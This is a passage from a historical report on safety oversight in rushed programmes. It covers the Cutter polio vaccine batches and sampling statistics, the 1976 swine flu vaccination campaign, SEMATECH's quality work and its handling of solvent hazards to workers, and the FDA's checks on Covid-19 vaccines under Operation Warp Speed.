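At two and a half days, N is 1.01 instead of 1, a difference no laboratory could have detected. At six days, N is still 0.01, or one infectious dose in every 50 cubic centimetres, and waiting another month would not reduce it. AAI blames this kind of cell debris for Cutter's failure.

The statisticians also checked production records. One manufacturer had made five consecutive batches from 104 separately treated pools of virus. Twelve of the pools still contained live virus when treatment should have finished. The statisticians compared the early curves for those 12 pools with the curves for 17 that had passed. The curves for the failed pools were no more bent than the others, so even a careful manufacturer could not have used them to tell which pools would fail.

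The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had already questioned whether the process killed all the virus. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines for the government, saw monkeys become paralysed after injections of Cutter vaccine. She told her superiors, but the government still granted the licences.

### What a sample can miss

If a liquid contains m live particles per litre, scattered at random, the chance that a sample of v litres contains none of them is e^(−mv). The revised rules of 1955 required testing 1.5 litres of finished vaccine. If a batch had one live particle per 10 litres, m would be 0.1, and the chance of finding nothing would be e^(−0.15), or about 86 percent. At one cubic centimetre per dose, such a batch of 100,000 doses would contain about ten live particles and would still usually pass. The laboratory would have to test 30 litres to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

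The formula is optimistic because it assumes the test always detects a single particle. Monkeys were less sensitive than tissue cultures, and even tissue cultures needed careful handling. Particles clumped in debris are also easier to miss than particles spread evenly through the liquid.

This arithmetic explains how a lightly contaminated batch can pass, but it doesn't fully explain the Cutter incident. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, reports that 70,000 of the 120,000 children who received contaminated doses had mild polio. If that is roughly right, live virus was common in those batches, and a sensitive test on half a litre should have found it. The small samples were therefore probably less to blame than tests that missed virus in them. According to TIME's *Cutter Verdict*, the Public Health Service reached a similar conclusion about the tests it required and drastically revised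 them.

### The batches that nobody reported

Officials relied on written records that covered only the batches a manufacturer wanted to sell. A firm that found live virus in a batch and threw the batch away did not have to report the failure. The Public Health Service blamed its own requirements for this gap, which could arise without any firm hiding anything. Each manufacturer knew about its own failures, but until the investigation nobody knew that, across the industry, live virus was fairly often surviving treatment that should have killed it.

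Discarded batches can be the only sign that the others are unsafe. If every batch at a plant contained one live particle per 10 litres, 86 percent of them would pass a 1.5-litre test. The batches that passed would be as contaminated as those that failed, but an official who saw only the passing results would see no sign of a problem.

Cornfield and colleagues proposed releasing vaccine only if it belonged to an unbroken run of batches that had passed, so that the plant would be judged as well as the batch. The imaginary plant has an 86 percent chance of passing once but only about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 times in a row. Twenty 1.5-litre samples total 30 litres, so the run provides as much evidence as the very large test that nobody wanted to do on a single batch.

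A long run of batches is less reassuring if a plant's quality varies. TIME reported that 11 of Cutter's 17 batches had caused no more polio than expected, while the other six had caused the outbreak. Even so, by the end of 1955, the committee that approved each batch was giving a plant's record for consistency as much weight as the batch's own tests.

On 28 April the Public Health Service also set up a polio surveillance unit in Atlanta, which collected case reports from every state and published its findings daily. The New York Times printed them on its front page for a month, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*. State and local doctors had already found the Cutter cases. The unit mainly helped by showing that most of the non-Cutter vaccine was safe, which made it much easier to restart the program once the new tests were ready.

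### The swine flu that never came

In January and February 1976, about 200 young men at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus that scientists thought was descended from the 1918 pandemic strain. One or two died and the rest were mildly ill, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by a federal health official of the time. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Congress passed a law under which the government took over the manufacturers' liability, and vaccination began in October. By December about 45 million people had received the vaccine, but nobody ever found the virus outside Fort Dix.

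Officials stopped the 1976 swine flu vaccination program after ten weeks because some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Between 3 and 10 percent of patients with the syndrome die, and a fifth still can't walk after six months. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the risk among people vaccinated in 1976 at 7.6 times the normal rate. That is about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinated people, or roughly 450 in all. Researchers still don't agree on how the vaccine could have caused the syndrome.

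No ordinary trial would have found this side effect. The formula for live particles also applies to rare side effects. At one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, a trial that vaccinated 5,000 people would have no extra cases e^(−0.05), or 95 percent, of the time. A trial would need to vaccinate 300,000 people for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, and one case would prove little because the syndrome also occurs without vaccination. Surveillance after vaccinations began was the only practical way to find the problem, and it worked well in 1976.

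Some of the excess might have come from increased reporting, because doctors report more of a disease when they know officials are looking for it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, written by the program's own leaders, says that leading epidemiologists debated this before most accepted that the excess appeared to be real. It also argues that the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed such a small risk if swine flu had been spreading. That is very likely true, but by December there was no swine flu for the vaccine to prevent.

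The swine flu program's decision-making was worse than its medical record. Joseph Califano had been secretary of health for less than two weeks in 1977 when he had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that his predecessors had withheld. He commissioned a review of the program, which became Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). The book criticised officials for deciding more in March 1976 than they needed to. They had to start making the vaccine then because production takes months, but they could have decided later whether to inject it. Instead, they committed to both at once, and nobody specified what evidence would lead the government to reconsider.

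One adviser, Russell Alexander, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was clear evidence of a pandemic. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that "you should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body". But he was quiet and didn't press the point, and other committee members only vaguely remembered him mentioning a stockpile.

Storing the vaccine was risky because flu can spread across a country in the weeks it takes to distribute doses and build immunity, so a cautious official could reasonably have rejected Alexander's plan in March. But by October, more than half a year had passed with no confirmed cases outside Fort Dix, and officials should have given that considerable weight. If they had scheduled a September review in advance, they would have had to discuss it before the first injection. Without a scheduled review, anyone who wanted to stop the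 program had to challenge something the president had announced in person.

### The rules that followed

After 1942, the only yellow fever vaccine the Army used was made without human serum, and Thomas and colleagues found no further reports of hepatitis from the vaccine among American troops. Sawyer's team had warned that blood plasma also carried a risk of hepatitis, which took longer to address. Plasma also came from pools of many donors, so one infected person could contaminate 500 bottles. In a study of men wounded in Normandy in 1944, the British Army found more jaundice among those given plasma than among those given whole blood.

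In response to the Cutter cases, the Public Health Service turned its minimum requirements for polio vaccine into binding regulations, inspected plants more often and created a larger Division of Biologics Standards to supervise manufacturers. Manufacturers had to test more vaccine, in tissue cultures as well as monkeys. They also had to repeat the test on each treated pool after three more days in formaldehyde, which would show whether inactivation of the virus had leveled off. The Public Health Service acknowledged that these changes delayed the supply of vaccine.

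In June 1977 the GAO recommended that health officials decide in advance when to formally re-evaluate any immunization program they had to start on limited evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg took up the idea in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. The rule is easy to adopt, but it works only if someone has the authority to act on the findings.

The 1976 program also left health departments much more prepared to look for rare side effects. When another swine flu spread in 2009, New York State recruited neurologists to report Guillain-Barré cases and checked their reports against hospital discharge records. In *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Surveillance during National Influenza Vaccination Campaign, New York, USA, 2009*, Giambrone, Zansky and colleagues (2013) counted 81 cases in both sources, 10 only in the neurologists' reports and 49 only in the hospital records. The neurologists alone would have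 missed more than a third of these cases. If the two systems find cases independently, both missed about six more (10 × 49 / 81).

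## What did SEMATECH do about quality and toxic chemicals?

SEMATECH's charter barred it from making chips for sale, so it had no product that could hurt a customer. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described the consortium's only product as new knowledge about how to make chips. The member companies wanted that knowledge so that fewer of their chips would fail. The chemicals in their plants could harm workers, but Congress had not told the consortium or its federal overseers to address this.

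### Who ran SEMATECH and who watched it

Fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in August 1987. Each committed to four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). Dues depended on a company's chip sales and generally ran from $1 million to $15 million a year, but every company had one vote on the board. Members lent the consortium nearly 60 percent of its technical staff, typically for two years.

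Congress authorized Defense Department grants to SEMATECH in December 1987. The law, now in the United States Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), capped public money at half of the research costs. Every year an independent commercial auditor had to check that SEMATECH had spent the federal share in line with the law, its charter and its operating plan. GAO reviewed those audits until Congress dropped the requirement in 1995, and also reported each year on the consortium's progress.

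The Defense Department assigned oversight to DARPA, its advanced research agency. Congress wanted industry to lead, so it limited the department's power to change the research program. DARPA still controlled the money, and it used that control early. Before signing an agreement in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to produce a detailed operating plan and to devote at least 20 percent of its spending to outside research. That spring it also told the board to appoint a chief executive or lose its funding, according to *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011). After that DARPA mostly attended meetings and gave advice. *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer, 1990), a report to Congress for the advisory council, praised the relationship as "close, non-intrusive, and highly productive".

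The advisory council was supposed to have seven business leaders and five senior officials, but in November 1989 GAO found that it had never met, because the Defense Department had not sent the business leaders' names to the president. In 1993 Congress replaced it with a council of 16. Nine seats went to people from chip makers, their suppliers and their customers, one to an academic, and six to officials responsible for defense, energy, commerce, science and economic policy. The new council had no seat for workers, the Environmental Protection Agency or the federal workplace safety agency.

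### Yield, and how to judge a machine

Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and a plant can find out whether the chip works only at the end. A speck of dust or a flake of a worker's cosmetics can ruin it. The main measure of quality was therefore yield, the percentage of chips on a wafer that work. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) gives average yields from VLSI Research, a firm that monitored the industry:

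| | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Japan | 75% | 79% | 85% | 93% |

If two plants spend the same amount on each wafer, the cost of a working chip is inversely proportional to yield. On that basis, an American chip cost 25 percent more than a Japanese one in 1986 (75/60 = 1.25) and 11 percent more in 1991 (93/84 = 1.11). The cost gap narrowed considerably even though Japanese plants cut their failure rate proportionally faster. The American failure rate was 1.6 times the Japanese rate in 1986 (40 percent against 25) and 2.3 times the Japanese rate in 1991 (16 percent against 7).

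SEMATECH first planned to build its own plant in Austin, Texas, work out the best manufacturing methods there and pass them to its members, spending more than 80 percent of its budget in-house. But chip makers compete largely on their methods, and *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that members were reluctant to share them. In early 1989 an internal study also found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced plants from American suppliers. SEMATECH switched to helping those suppliers make better machines, which every member could buy, and by 1991 about 48 percent of its budget went to outside research.

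SEMATECH needed a common way to judge machines. Engineers first ran planned experiments to find the settings at which a machine worked best. They then tested its performance over a long period of work, which they called a marathon run. Some machines were also tested at high volumes on members' production lines. The supplier received the results and could fix what had failed.

SEMATECH also wrote a model of what a machine costs over its life, including the wafers it spoils. As a hypothetical example, suppose one machine costs $1 million and ruins 2 percent of wafers, while another costs $1.5 million and ruins 1 percent. Over five years, each processes 250,000 wafers worth $500 apiece at that stage. The first machine spoils $2.5 million worth of wafers and the second $1.25 million, so the second costs $750,000 less overall, despite its higher purchase price. Texas Instruments told GAO that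 bad wafers often cost far more than the machine and its running expenses. At least eight of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had adopted the model.

This gave the buyer a reason to reject a bad machine, which the Army's managers at Lockland did not seem to have when they needed engines. SEMATECH was also in a hurry, with milestones to meet and Japanese rivals to catch, yet yields rose. That supports the idea that haste does less damage when the customer pays for defects. The support is modest because SEMATECH had no monthly delivery quota, and a chip maker can measure its losses much more easily than an air force can trace a crash to a gear.

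Other programs dealt with how companies treated their suppliers. In June 1990 the members approved guidelines called Partnering for Total Quality, under which they would tell key suppliers about their plans and about recurring faults in the suppliers' machines. SEMATECH wrote 16 training courses on statistics, reliability and quality management for suppliers, many of which were too small to develop their own. Shared specifications also helped. One supplier was trying to develop 28 custom subsystems at once for different customers until a SEMATECH team ranked them and made the top ten the standard version, which saved nine months.

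From 1990 to 1992 GAO followed a group of these suppliers. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (GAO, 1992) reports that executives at 23 of 26 suppliers said relations with the member companies had improved since the guidelines. VLSI Research's 1990 survey of equipment buyers found that downtime, their top complaint for 15 years, had fallen to sixth place.

### The rescue of GCA

SEMATECH's largest effort went into steppers, the machines that project a circuit's pattern onto the wafer. By 1991, Japanese companies had more than 80 percent of the world market. SEMATECH spent $145 million on this kind of equipment between 1988 and 1992, mostly with two American suppliers, including GCA, a subsidiary of General Signal.

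The consortium bought 14 of GCA's existing steppers and placed them with four member companies so that their experience could help GCA design its next model. IBM bought its four at the end of the trial, while Advanced Micro Devices leased two and returned two. Digital Equipment chose GCA's new model for a new plant, and in July 1992 GAO reported that the two suppliers' new machines had closed the technology gap.

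In 1993 General Signal closed GCA after failing to find a buyer. By most accounts the steppers were good, so the testing had probably worked. SEMATECH could improve the steppers but could not make its own members buy enough of them. Chip makers also needed someone to service a stepper for years, and most had already built their plants around Japanese machines. Mayer had written in 1990 that GCA's relations with its customers "had been virtually severed".

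### Did SEMATECH save the industry?

GAO thought SEMATECH had worked well overall. In 1992 the consortium was on schedule to show that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. GAO credited the companies' leadership and the close attention of their senior executives. It also had many criticisms. SEMATECH was heading for parity rather than the world leadership it had promised. It had been slow to notice how weak the suppliers were, and it was using only about 60 percent of the capacity of its expensive plant. Nobody had set criteria for ending federal funding.

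Harris and LSI Logic had joined SEMATECH for better manufacturing methods but told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992.

American chip makers' share of the world market rose from 34.9 percent in 1990 to 36.5 percent in 1991, according to the research firm Dataquest. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap in yields. GAO said SEMATECH's part in the market recovery was "not clear", and AT&T, a SEMATECH member, warned that American companies usually held their share in recessions and lost it when sales picked up. Benzmiller notes that many people credit changes in demand and a shift toward more specialized chips for the recovery.

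The timing of the gains in American yields weakens the strongest claims for SEMATECH. Yields rose by 24 points between 1987 and 1991, and 14 of those points came by 1989. But SEMATECH opened its plant only in November 1988, and in June 1989 it had just three contracts with suppliers. Better machines from those contracts could not have been running in many factories that year. A large workshop on plant design that SEMATECH held in November 1988 may have helped a little, but the members must have achieved most of the early gain themselves. More plausibly, SEMATECH contributed after 1989 and kept some suppliers in business.

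In 1994 William Spencer, SEMATECH's chief executive, asked for no more federal money, and the grants ended after fiscal 1996.

### Clean rooms and miscarriages

A clean room protects chips from contamination by the people working in it. Its filters remove dust but not solvent vapors, and its fans recirculate much of the air. Chip makers also used dangerous gases such as arsine, phosphine and silane. According to CPEO, an environmental group, campaigners in California's Silicon Valley first learned about these chemicals from sick women on the production lines and received a federal grant in the mid-1970s to work on the problem.

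Glycol ethers were among the solvents. They kept the light-sensitive coating liquid while workers applied it to the wafer. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health warned that two of them had harmed reproduction in animals. Three studies of chip workers followed, all funded by the industry. Each compared the share of pregnancies that ended in miscarriage among exposed women and other women. A risk ratio of 2 means that the exposed women miscarried twice as often.

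| Study | Exposed group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Equipment, published 1988 | Women in the diffusion area | 2.2 (1.1–3.6) |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, published 1995 | All women in clean rooms | 1.4 (0.95–2.1) |
| IBM, published 1996 | Women with the highest potential exposure to glycol ethers | 2.8 (1.4–5.6) |

Harris Pastides and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts interviewed workers at a Digital plant. In the diffusion area, where furnaces drive other elements into the silicon, 7 of 18 pregnancies had ended in miscarriage. In photolithography, where workers used the light-sensitive coating, 5 of 16 had. The comparison group's rate was 17.8 percent, and at that rate each area would have had about three miscarriages. These numbers are very small, the women relied on memory, and the study could not identify which chemical was responsible.

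The industry association then paid for a much larger study by Marc Schenker's group at the University of California, Davis, covering 14 companies. The overall increase in miscarriages could just about have been chance, since the confidence interval includes 1. But the risk was concentrated among women who did photolithography and etching, and it was highest among those most exposed to glycol ethers. The researchers also tested daily urine samples from about 400 women to detect very early miscarriages that a woman might not notice. These tests also suggested a higher risk, but they covered too few pregnancies for a firm conclusion. Adolfo Correa and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University found that the risk at two IBM plants rose with potential exposure to glycol ethers.

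Together with the animal tests, these studies make a strong case against glycol ethers, though any one study alone would be easy to doubt. The companies that paid for the studies had good reason to want a different result.

Digital and IBM were founding members of SEMATECH. Digital's results were public by early 1987, before the consortium existed, so at least one company on the board knew about the problem from the start.

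### What the overseers could see

Federal auditors tracked SEMATECH's money carefully. They reported to Congress that it had bought a memory tester for $500,000 and sold it two years later for $105,000. They also found that by the end of 1991 the members' contributions were ahead of the government's, as the law required, by $4.6 million. When they asked whether members had charged their dues back to the government through other contracts, they found that five of 13 had included some of the cost in their overheads.

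The same spending tables have no line for workers' health or the environment. They list $12.8 million for "contamination-free manufacturing", which meant keeping the wafers free of contamination. Buyers did not usually pay for a worker's miscarriage, but they did pay for spoiled wafers, so the lifetime cost model counted the wafers.

DARPA could have threatened to withhold money over toxic chemicals, as it had over the operating plan in 1988. But the law gave it no health standard to enforce, and DARPA itself wanted a strong supply of chips for weapons. Outsiders had even less information than DARPA. Congress had exempted technical data that SEMATECH gave the government in confidence from the Freedom of Information Act, and the exemption could have covered details of the chemicals SEMATECH used.

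### The campaign for a cleaner chip

When SEMATECH's first five years of federal funding ran out in 1992, the Campaign for Responsible Technology asked Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of the consortium, with its own line in the budget. The campaign, a coalition of community, labor and environmental groups, also raised worker health, pointing to the solvents' effects on reproduction.

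The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* describes how SEMATECH responded to the campaign. The campaigners met its officials in August 1991 and asked which dangerous substances it used and how it planned to eliminate them. They got no answer. In September, after a local organizer criticized it in the press, SEMATECH wrote that it would not continue the dialogue. In November, on the day the campaign published its own letters to two members of Congress, SEMATECH wrote again to say it was open to dialogue. It still did not supply a list of the substances.

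SEMATECH's spokesman said that it was already doing "a tremendous amount of work in this area", which was partly true. SEMATECH had demonstrated a way to reuse acids and had replaced arsine, a very poisonous gas, with solid arsenic in some uses. Reprocessing also made the acid purer, which would have appealed even to a chip maker with no interest in the environment.

Campaigners later said they had won and that Congress had set aside $10 million of the next $100 million grant for cleaner manufacturing. The permanent law on SEMATECH contains no such requirement, but their account could still be true, because Congress often attaches conditions to a single year's funding without adding them to permanent law.

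In fiscal 1994 SEMATECH invested more than $20 million in 46 projects with environmental, safety or health aims, according to Research Triangle Institute's *Workshop on Pollution Prevention Research Needs for the Semiconductor and Electronic Industries* (1995). That was about a tenth of its total budget, if the budget was still close to $200 million. The $20 million overstates spending on safety, because it includes projects that aimed mainly at better manufacturing and also had a safety benefit.

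Some of the money paid for work on silane, a gas that can catch fire on contact with air. Engineers compared the best safety controls in the industry and looked for substitutes for the gas. Others measured the by-products of chip making, partly so that plants could choose the right protective equipment. Another group tested a burner for fluorine-based gases that warm the climate. The burner destroyed more than 90 percent of most of these gases but less than 80 percent of one. It also produced other pollutants and cost $45,000 to $100,000 a year to own. The projects on the institute's list would have made many plants safer, but none tracked workers' health.

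The work continued after the 1992 campaign. The industry's road map sets out the problems that chip makers and suppliers need to solve over the coming years. In 1994 it made environment, safety and health one of its eight main areas, and SEMATECH led the revision of that chapter. Later editions kept the chapter. In 1996 a new university center for cleaner chip making opened with $1 million a year each from the National Science Foundation and the industry's research body.

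By then most American chip makers had voluntarily stopped using the suspect glycol ethers, according to NSF (1996). The miscarriage studies probably influenced them more than the budget line did, because a company that had paid for such a finding would have found it very hard to defend doing nothing. The federal workplace safety agency, which could have forced the change, proposed a strict exposure limit in 1993 but withdrew it ten years later, when hardly anyone still used the chemicals.

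## Which checks did Operation Warp Speed keep, and how did it save time?

The government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 and wanted the first Covid-19 vaccine doses by January 2021, about eight months later. SEMATECH, by contrast, had years to improve a machine before a factory depended on it. On 11 December, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, less than a year after scientists in China published the virus's genetic code. It authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later. The FDA kept most of its usual checks on vaccines, although it made much weaker decisions that year about two treatments and a large number of blood tests.

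The health and defense departments ran the program together, with a vaccine-industry scientist as chief adviser and an Army general in charge of operations. Peter Marks, the head of FDA's vaccine center, helped plan Warp Speed but left early on so he could review its vaccines independently. Robertson and Wu list FDA among the agencies in the program, which could have left the agency judging its own work. The partnership dissolved by the end of 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), and the health department took over what remained.

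### How the program saved time

Companies normally test a vaccine in animals and then in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 usually has fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 has up to a few hundred, and phase 3 has thousands. GAO asked the six Warp Speed companies what they had done differently:

| Step | Usual practice | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal safety studies | Before the first human trial | Partly during human trials, or borrowed from similar vaccines |
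| Review between phases 2 and 3 | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After good trial results | During the trials |
| Safety follow-up before general use | At least six months after the last dose | A median of two months |

Much of the time saved came from research done before 2020. All six companies used a platform, a technology that can be reused for different vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, which gives cells the instructions for making one protein from the virus. No licensed vaccine had used it before, but researchers had studied it for years. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of its platform and did not repeat them for Covid-19. None of the companies had to grow the virus, which saved time and avoided a safety problem that polio vaccine makers had failed to prevent in 1955.

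Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1, but only after reviewing early safety and antibody results. In GAO's *What Manufacturing Challenges Could Delay Vaccine Distribution?* (2021), an auditor explains that companies reviewed phase 1 data as they arrived, so that phase 2 could begin almost as soon as phase 1 ended. Much of the time they saved would normally have been spent waiting. Companies wait partly to protect their money, since later phases cost far more than earlier ones, but the government had taken on much of that financial risk and had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020.

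Some shortcuts left companies knowing less about their vaccines. One company told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the lowest effective dose. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that had the best chance of working, and accepted that this might be more than people needed.

The program also backed several vaccines at once, with two on each of three platforms. To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose each platform has a 70 percent chance of working against Covid-19, and each vaccine on a working platform has a 60 percent chance of success. A single vaccine then has a 42 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 59 percent for two vaccines on one platform (0.7 × (1 − 0.4²)) and 93 percent for all six (1 − 0.41³). Backing several vaccines also made it easier to stop a trial for safety reasons, because the country did not depend on any one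 of them.

The last time saving came from how quickly volunteers caught the disease in the autumn of 2020, because a phase 3 trial has to wait for those infections.

### What FDA still required

In June 2020, before any American phase 3 trial of a Warp Speed vaccine had begun, FDA published the standard it would apply, reprinted in its *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020). Trials had to assign volunteers at random to vaccine or placebo, without the volunteers or their doctors knowing which. The vaccine had to cut the risk of disease by at least 50 percent, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 percent.

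Vaccine experts disagreed about whether 50 percent was too low or too demanding, as Heidt, in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*, reported. The second number did more to determine the length of the trials. If a vaccine exactly halves the risk, a trial needs roughly 150 cases of Covid-19 before the lower end of the interval rises above 30 percent. Pfizer planned its final analysis for 164 cases and Moderna for 151. (FDA later dropped the 50 percent minimum and asked companies to justify their targets instead, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*.)

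The need for cases is also why the trials were so large. For safety alone, the FDA usually wants at least 3,000 vaccinated people. The phase 3 trials of Warp Speed vaccines aimed for 30,000 volunteers or more, because a smaller trial would have taken much longer to record enough infections. The vaccines therefore had safety data from several times the usual minimum number of people, though over a shorter period.

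FDA was especially worried about enhanced disease, in which vaccinated people become sicker than unvaccinated people when infected. Experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had caused it in animals. FDA let some companies start human trials before finishing animal tests for enhanced disease, but expected the results before they enrolled large numbers of people. It also wanted phase 3 trials to record enough severe cases, generally at least five in the placebo group, to show whether vaccinated people were doing worse.

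FDA recommended that an independent data and safety monitoring board watch each trial. One federal board oversaw most of the government-backed trials, and Pfizer, which took no federal money for development, had its own. The federal board showed its independence in March 2021 by challenging a major supplier. After AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79 percent effective in the American trial, the board wrote to the company and to federal officials that the figure relied on outdated data. The government made the objection public within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76 percent that week.

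FDA required companies to report any lots they had started but not accepted for release. This addressed a gap that had mattered in 1955, when polio vaccine makers could throw away failed batches without reporting them. FDA also generally expected at least three consistent lots from each factory. The next section covers a Baltimore plant where these checks came under heavy strain.

Finally, FDA promised that its outside advisory committee would discuss each vaccine in an open session. The committee met on Pfizer's vaccine on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention. Some who voted against it objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds, because the trial had enrolled fewer than 200 of them.

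### Eight cases against 162

Pfizer's trial began in late July 2020 with a target of 30,000 people, which the company later raised to 44,000. The main analysis covered about 36,000 participants with no sign of earlier infection and counted cases that began at least a week after the second dose. There were 8 cases among vaccinated people and 162 among those who got the placebo, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper by German and Austrian allergy societies.

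The two groups were nearly the same size, so the calculation is short:

efficacy = 1 − 8/162 = 0.95

The 95 percent confidence interval for the vaccine's efficacy ran from 90.3 to 97.6 percent, far above FDA's minimum of 30 percent. If the vaccine had done nothing, about 85 of the 170 cases would have been in the vaccinated group. If it had halved the risk, about 57 would have been. The vaccinated group had only 8 cases, too few for chance to plausibly explain under either assumption.

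The 162 placebo cases were only about 0.9 percent of the placebo group. If Covid-19 had been a tenth as common, the trial would have had about 17 cases in the same period and would have provided much weaker evidence.

### What 20,000 vaccinated people can't show

A trial can measure a benefit this large with a few hundred cases, but rare harms are much harder to find. As with the swine flu vaccine, the chance that none of *n* vaccinated people has a given side effect is about e^(−*np*), where *p* is its true rate. This chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So if none of them has the side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*.

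*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends the "rule of three" to people who monitor drug safety. If a side effect never appears in a trial, dividing 3 by the number of people vaccinated gives a likely upper limit on its rate. For 20,000 vaccinated people, that limit is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. A side effect at just under that rate could go unseen in the trial and still harm about 15,000 people if 100 million were vaccinated.

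If a trial vaccinates only 100 teenagers and all of them stay well, the true rate of a side effect among teenagers could still be as high as 3 in 100. A side effect is even harder to detect if the illness also occurs without the vaccine, as Guillain-Barré syndrome does.

Severe allergic reactions were the first example of a problem found through national reporting, which identified it within weeks. By January 2021, officials had counted 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. At Pfizer's rate, there would be an 80 percent chance of no cases among 20,000 vaccinated people, and the companies had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines from their trials. More than 70 percent of the reactions came within 15 minutes, so clinics could handle most of them by asking people to wait before leaving.

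### The fight over two months

In the summer of 2020, the FDA decided to ask for a median follow-up of two months after the last dose, meaning at least half the volunteers would have been observed for that long. Marks argued that the most serious side effects of vaccines often appear in the first several weeks, according to The Pantagraph's *White House blocks FDA guidelines would slow virus vaccine approval*. The FDA also wanted to be sure the protection was not short-lived.

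The request made it almost impossible to have a vaccine before the election on 3 November. Half the volunteers had to complete two months of follow-up after their second dose. Someone who joined Pfizer's trial on its first day, 27 July, had a second dose in mid-August and reached two months in mid-October, but most volunteers had joined much later.

According to a later account by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, FDA told the companies informally about the two-month follow-up period while they were designing their trials, then sent formal guidance to the health department and the White House in September. Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, and other officials objected to the follow-up period. On 23 September President Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. A senior official told the Associated Press that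 there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, according to WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*.

The White House could hold up the vaccine guidelines even though they were not binding on companies. The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines* attributes this power partly to an October 2019 executive order. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn refused to change the text because any change would become public and reduce confidence in the vaccines. On 29 September, Marks warned him that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way would.

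Nine of the companies had pledged in early September to seek authorization only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial, and the companies were not asking for a lower standard. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) reports that Johnson & Johnson already seemed to be planning on two months of safety data. The pledge was in each company's own interest, because selling a harmful vaccine would have damaged its other products too.

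FDA staff then published the advice another way, in the briefing papers that the agency posts before an advisory committee meets. On 6 October FDA posted the papers for the 22 October meeting, with an appendix summarizing the advice it had already given companies, including the two months of follow-up. Hahn had told the White House that the papers were coming but had not asked permission. Later that day Meadows called to say that the formal guidance was approved. Trump called the guidance "another political hit job".

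The subcommittee had a Democratic majority, and its account relies heavily on Hahn, who had reason to present himself as standing firm. But emails and text messages from the time support the account, and Trump made his objections in public.

The pressure continued on 11 December, when Meadows reportedly told Hahn to authorize Pfizer's vaccine by the end of the day or resign. FDA authorized it that day. By then the data were complete, the committee had voted, and Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the agency would go ahead. The threat may have saved some hours, but it probably did not change the decision.

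### Three pauses in the United States

In three prominent cases, companies or officials in the United States stopped giving a Warp Speed vaccine after one or more people had fallen ill:

| What stopped | Reason | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's trials, September 2020 | One British volunteer with a neurological illness | Six days in Britain, nearly seven weeks in the United States |
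| Johnson & Johnson's trial, October 2020 | One volunteer with a blood clot in the brain | 11 days |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccinations, April 2021 | Six women with clots in the brain, one of whom died, after 6.8 million doses | Ten days |

AstraZeneca paused its American trial for a long time after a participant became ill, though reviewers did not establish that the vaccine had caused the illness. The pause badly delayed AstraZeneca while Pfizer and Moderna carried on, which shows why it helped to have several vaccines.

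Johnson & Johnson's case is more troubling. Its investigators found no clear cause for the volunteer's clot, and the trial resumed. The six women in April had clots together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that normally help clots form. Doctors later recognized the same rare combination in the volunteer. By the time vaccination resumed on 23 April, officials had found 15 cases among nearly 8 million vaccinated people. All 15 were women, and three had died.

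A year later the total was 60 cases with nine deaths, or about 3 cases per million doses. At that rate, the trial, which vaccinated 22,000 people, had about a 7 percent chance of including even one case. It did include one, but that was not enough to prove a link. In May 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

### The same agency's weaker decisions

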